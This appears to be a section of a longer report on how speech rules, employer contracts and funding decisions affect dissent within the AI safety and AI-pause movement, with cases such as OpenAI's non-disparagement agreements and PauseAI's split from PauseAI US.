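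Treaties cause the most confusion about what counts as a call for violence. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a worldwide halt to advanced AI. Critics sometimes describe this as a call for violence, and in one sense it is, because an airstrike could kill people. But most laws depend on force, and governments can use it in ways that a private attacker can't. They can announce a rule in advance, inspect suspected violations and give the owner a chance to comply. Officials also have to answer for their decisions, at least in democracies. The unilateralist's curse is weaker too, since many people usually have to agree before a government acts.

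Governments can still be wrong to use force, since a strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might start a war that kills far more people than any private attacker could. The proposed treaty therefore needs more criticism than most proposals, and a rule against discussing violence would prevent that criticism. Supporters couldn't say how governments would enforce the treaty, and critics couldn't ask how many people might die. The definition of violence matters even more when a funder applies it, because a rejected applicant can't get around the decision by posting somewhere else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reportedly has a rule on calls for violence.

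Some critics of the movement blame a much wider range of speech. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people even without an explicit call for violence. This is plausible, and the suspect's essay did warn of human extinction. But to keep such language from anxious readers, leaders would have to forbid the claim that AI may soon kill everyone, which is the movement's reason for existing.

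Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. He warned that people whose fears are ignored may grow resentful and, in a few cases, more extreme. Leaders can reduce the danger without hiding their beliefs by telling frightened readers what they can lawfully do, and by blaming the race between companies more than one man's character.

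The narrowest rule in the table seems best, with a few additions. Moderators should also delete threats, praise for attacks, and private details such as addresses. They would still face hard cases. For example, "A Eulogy for Man" praises a man who kills for his ideas by fighting in wars, but the piece never names a target. A moderator who found it on her forum could write to its author as well as remove it.

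Similarly, if a newcomer asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, she could tell him that advocating it would, and then ask him privately what had made him wonder. Most volunteers aren't trained for that conversation, so a group should decide beforehand who will have it and where to send someone who needs a doctor. If the newcomer mentions a target or a date, she should keep a copy of the messages and call the police.

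## How control of money, jobs and membership affects dissent

People can keep quiet about strategy even when no leader has banned criticism. A researcher may say nothing because she expects to lose a grant, a job or friends if she criticizes the strategy. There is then no ban for anyone to object to, and leaders may mistake her silence for agreement.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which he calls preference falsification. Everyone who does this adds to the pressure on others by making the apparent majority larger. Opinion can therefore seem settled for years and then change in weeks. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone.

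Suppose ten researchers at one organisation all privately think its treaty campaign is a mistake. One will say so whatever the others do. Another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. After the first researcher speaks, the rest follow in turn, and the director learns that all ten disagree with her. But suppose the researcher who was waiting for one colleague has just taken out a mortgage and decides to wait for two. The first researcher speaks and nobody follows. The director concludes that she has one critic and nine supporters, although all ten still think the campaign is a mistake.

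Silence is poor evidence of agreement, but it also doesn't support a critic who claims that everyone secretly agrees with him. Any unpopular critic can claim this. Testing it requires learning what people say in private, in anonymous surveys or after they leave.

### Complaining and leaving

Another economist, Albert Hirschman, argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can complain or leave when an organisation they belong to gets worse, and that a credible threat to leave makes a complaint stronger. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to complain.

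Critics who stay can also lose their influence. Hirschman gave the example of officials in President Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues accepted them in the role of doubter, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. A safety researcher at an AI company may likewise be free to object but have no effect on what the company does.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had organised for effective altruism for a decade and worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She chose to leave, though she says campaigning for a pause in AI development forced her to quit. She mostly stopped posting on the Effective Altruism Forum after its moderators reprimanded her for how she criticised its members. Later she told the forum's readers that persuading them was no longer worth her time. Some readers found this unfair, since several of them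 agreed with her about the AI companies. Another thought her anger would attract people who felt they had to either keep quiet or give up on the cause.

Employees can also protest by resigning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's safety. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that others then left, including Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Josh Engels, another DeepMind safety researcher, announced around the same time that he had left three weeks earlier.

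Zvi Mowshowitz called this a "preference cascade" in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, because each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Kuran's theory fits only part of what happened. Engels had already resigned, so Coxon can only have affected when he talked about it. Many members of the public probably changed their minds or started paying attention, rather than revealing a view they had been hiding. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that people were less receptive to earlier warnings, and that the Hugging Face attack and AI's advances in mathematics had changed this before Coxon resigned.

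### OpenAI's contracts

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from disclosing its existence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no criticism or because they had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

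Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. The company soon told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return. That summer, Anthropic admitted that it had put similar promises in severance agreements, though without tying them to vested equity, and said former staff were free to raise safety concerns.

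It is unclear how much criticism the contracts prevented, because some signers may have had nothing critical to say. But the threat was in writing, which makes this the best-documented case of an AI company using money to discourage dissent.

The pressure didn't end with the contracts. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. A 2025 California law now protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or inside their company, but it wasn't designed to protect employees who publicly say their employer's whole strategy is wrong.

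In September 2026 Mowshowitz discussed a set of interviews with AI company employees about extinction, published by the nonprofit Palisade Research. He noted that such interviews tend to come from former employees. He said current employees face cultural pressure not to talk and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. That is probably part of the explanation, although the most worried employees are also the most likely to have left. A former OpenAI employee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that this might well kill everyone, and that money and status affect even people who think they are immune.

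### A critical paper and its reception

In December 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They also objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach of some of the field's most prominent scholars. Although the paper wasn't about AI strategy, the people it criticised had supplied many of the movement's ideas and much of its money.

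In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer and Kemp said that their paper "Democratising Risk" was the most emotionally draining work they had done, and that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some colleagues, often senior ones, told them privately that criticising central figures could cut off funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. By their account, some of these people tried to stop the paper from appearing, largely because they feared offending funders. Many people in the community privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for writing a paper they wouldn't have dared to write themselves.

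Many effective altruists who read drafts had judged the arguments on their merits and helped to improve them. William MacAskill replied to the post that he was sorry about what the two had gone through, and offered to find funding for detailed criticism of effective altruism and of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. He promised to consider suggestions by the end of January. Others had told the two that the community already welcomed criticism, or that the paper wasn't rigorous.

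Cremer and Kemp said the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. This could be because loyalty distorted reviewers' judgement, or because the reviewers who knew the criticised ideas best had found mistakes in the paper. About 20 people reviewed the drafts, around half of them chosen by Cremer and Kemp because they were expected to be sceptical.

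They said they didn't know whether the fear of losing money was justified, and no funder is known to have punished them. But their post is good evidence that the fear existed, because several senior people acted on it. A funder can cause this fear without threatening anyone or even knowing about the paper.

### How common the fear is

There seems to be no good survey of how many people in AI safety or effective altruism keep quiet out of fear. In a 2024 paper on the culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A researcher who gets her reading, job leads and prizes from the same community has a lot to lose by falling out with it. That gives her a reason to be afraid, but it doesn't show that she keeps quiet.

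Forum votes offer a little evidence. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that comments in which Elmore accused the community of being too close to AI companies had scores of 51 and 39, which means many readers approved. A post that called readers deluded sell-outs scored only 3, from 60 votes. The reader had the impression that harsh posts lose votes whether or not they are right. Elmore replied that she thought many of the forum's younger and less involved readers liked the idea of a pause, and that her quarrel was with the insiders in the San Francisco Bay Area. Forum votes are secret, so they are weak evidence of what people with jobs and grants to protect would say under their own names.

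An anonymous survey would help, but people who fear for their jobs may not trust it. A method called randomised response protects them better. The researcher asks, "In the past year, have you held back a criticism of strategy because you feared for your job or funding?" Each person tosses a coin in private, then answers yes if it lands heads and honestly if it lands tails, so nobody can tell from a yes whether that person held back a criticism.

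If 200 people take part and 130 say yes, about 100 of them said yes because of their coin flip. The other 30 were among the roughly 100 people who answered honestly, so about 30% of that group had held back a criticism. Protecting people in this way makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 17% and 43%. Leaders would still learn more from this than from counting public objections.

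### The fund's reported rule

A LessWrong commenter claimed in 2026 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had told PauseAI it could not receive money. The commenter said this was because the fund had stopped supporting advocacy of any kind and also refused to fund anything resembling a call for violence. The fund supposedly defined such calls broadly enough to include a joke in which a fictional character advocates violence.

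This is one commenter's account, not the fund's, and it leaves unclear why the fund turned PauseAI down. If the fund had really stopped paying for advocacy, it would have rejected the group even without a rule on violence. A fund is also entitled to prefer research to campaigning. The rule on violence matters more for dissent, because an applicant who doesn't know what it forbids may avoid much that it allows.

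One of Elmore's demands shows how hard it is to draw that line. She has called for trials of AI company employees, including safety researchers, modelled on the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. One reader regarded this as an indirect call for state violence, because the Nuremberg court had people hanged for acts that no written law had defined as crimes at the time. Another replied that societies hold trials so that people don't resort to violence. Applicants can only guess which reader a fund would agree with.

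The commenter suspected that the refusal had made PauseAI anxious about upsetting big funders and their allies, and that this anxiety was the reason for its rule against attacking people's character. This is a guess about motives, and PauseAI may just think that such attacks don't work.

Donors also have a practical reason for broad rules. In another forum discussion, a donor explained that he had first tried to deal with problem grants one at a time, but he couldn't predict well enough which ones he would regret and had no time to get to know everyone in the community. He may have been right about his limits, but a broad exclusion also shuts out people who have done nothing he would object to.

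### PauseAI disowns PauseAI US

The dispute over character peaked around the beginning of September 2026, when PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, emailed supporters that the organisation "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". In November 2025, PauseAI had still listed Elmore among its national chapter leaders.

PauseAI and PauseAI US are legally separate, so while Stop AI could remove its own co-founders, as Goldman reported, PauseAI could only announce that Elmore didn't speak for it. PauseAI had distanced itself more mildly earlier in 2026, when Fournes and his colleague Matilda da Rui noted in an appeal for money, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, that PauseAI US had different leaders and a different approach. One reader replied that the public doesn't make this distinction, and that whatever one group does reflects on the other. Another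 thought it impossible to judge PauseAI without considering what PauseAI US had done, and asked for more candour.

The email said that PauseAI points out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, and that it wouldn't win by vilifying people it wanted to bring into negotiations. The dispute was much more about manner than strategy. Both groups organise ordinary citizens to ask governments to pause AI development. They differ somewhat over whom to persuade, since PauseAI hopes that AI safety researchers will come to support a pause, while Elmore has largely given up on them.

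Elmore thinks politeness has failed. She has written that it is wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them, or even to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity, and that there is no right way to say this because the people concerned don't want to hear it. One reader, who wasn't convinced, summarised her argument that this is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public accusations bring in donors and volunteers.

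Elmore shows little interest in a reconciliation. In the title of an essay on infighting, she rejected the idea that the Judean People's Front should make peace with the People's Front of Judea, two quarrelling rebel groups in the film *Life of Brian*. That autumn, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she told Liron Shapira that her organisation's full name was PauseAI US, "so nobody get confused". Shapira hosts the podcast Doom Debates and volunteers for her group.

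Many members of the movement agreed with PauseAI about the separation, though not necessarily about the reasons for it. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organisation's name. Someone involved with PauseAI's British group had hesitated to join because they assumed it approved of Elmore's approach. One safety advocate said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he meant as a joke. Another reader had also taken the post seriously and didn't blame her for doing so.

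Personal attacks can suppress dissent as well as express it. A researcher who thinks a pause would backfire may keep quiet if she expects someone to call her evil, just as she would if she feared losing her grant. Elmore would probably answer that people who endanger everyone ought to feel uncomfortable. But the attacks also affect people who only disagree about how to reduce the danger.

### Judging people's character

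PauseAI's rule drew more criticism than its decision did. One commenter called it absurd to treat an attack on someone's character as a kind of violence, because people can't cooperate ethically unless they can judge whom to trust. Campaigners make this judgement whenever they decide whether to trust a chief executive's word.

Others defended the distinction between conduct and character. One compared it to marriage counselling, where couples can often work on a complaint about what one of them does, but seldom on the claim that one of them is a bad person. Another pointed out that a harmful act doesn't by itself prove bad character, because it matters whether the person knows it is harmful. An engineer whose work is harmful may sincerely believe that it makes AI safer.

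A commenter suggested a compromise in which organisations report conduct and individuals judge character. PauseAI could state that OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and that he was still in charge after it tried. A member could add, in her own name, that she doesn't trust him. The commenter argued that supporters tend to repeat whatever an organisation says, and that nobody can know another person's mind well enough for a judgement of it to become a party line.

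This would work well for ordinary members but less well for leaders. When the director of a campaign calls someone evil on her personal account, most readers will assume the campaign agrees. Elmore reportedly treats her judgements as those of PauseAI US. Organisations also have to decide whom to trust before they make agreements. They can base that decision on conduct, for example by saying that a company has broken two promises and that they won't rely on a third.

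PauseAI's email didn't meet this standard very well. One reader noticed that it hardly quoted Elmore, so supporters who hadn't followed the dispute couldn't judge her conduct. Another guessed that PauseAI had stated a broad principle because a full account would have looked petty. But a broad principle restricts everyone in the organisation, and the problem was one person's posts. The principle is also hard to reconcile with another of PauseAI's stated values, that it doesn't sugarcoat its message.

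### When a refusal silences people

Funders and allies can reply that refusing to support a group doesn't silence it. They have limited money and turn down most people who ask, and nobody has a right to an endorsement. If they had to support every critic to prove their tolerance, they couldn't turn down critics whose work is bad.

PauseAI US is good evidence for this reply. Elmore says Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and she accuses it of serving Anthropic's interests. Rob Bensinger has criticised the same funder's influence more mildly. But other donors, one of whom gave $90,000, have funded her group's budget of about $440,000 a year. The group kept meeting congressional staff after PauseAI disowned it, and Elmore told Shapira that the staff had become far more receptive since Coxon's resignation. The refusals may even have made her more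 outspoken. When a reader criticised her tone, she answered that he couldn't threaten to withdraw support she had never had.

Funders have more influence over dissent when a group has no other source of money. PauseAI raised about $600,000 in its first three years, and in 2026 it said its money would run out in October. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the British group cost about £100,000 a year to run and relied on funding from PauseAI that would last only until the middle of 2026. If a funder rejected PauseAI because of something an American campaigner wrote, a group in London could therefore have to close even if it had never written anything similar.

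A group is far more likely to close if funders copy each other's decisions than if they decide independently, even though no single funder has silenced it. Suppose a group applies to five funders and each has a 60% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If four of them copy the fifth, it is 60%. Funders in a small movement talk to each other and often trust the same advisers, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

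Other donors can't always fill the gap when a funder withdraws. According to a respondent in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, had paid for much of Rethink Priorities' work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals before it stopped funding those areas. Good Ventures wasn't punishing anyone for dissent, but its withdrawal still put projects at risk. Although another fund agreed to support the research on insects through 2026, other projects had no secure funding.

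The reply also fails when a funder refuses funding because of what someone said. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit* describes a case outside AI in which the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund withdrew $250,000, a quarter of a charity's annual budget. The cut was one of several that charity leaders linked to statements about the war in Gaza. The charity could still post whatever it liked, but the fund's other grantees had learned that a post might lose them their funding. No case this clear has come to light among the movement's funders.

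Funders could make applicants less afraid to dissent without paying for work they think is bad. They could publish their rules, including what counts as a call for violence, and tell rejected applicants which rule or weakness led to the rejection. If a funder has a personal stake in a company that an applicant criticises, as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn do with Anthropic, someone without a stake could decide on the application. Funders could also give groups a year's notice before ending their grants, so that they have time to find other donors. Some applicants would still suspect that their opinions had counted against them, and a funder can't easily prove otherwise except by giving money to people who have criticised it.
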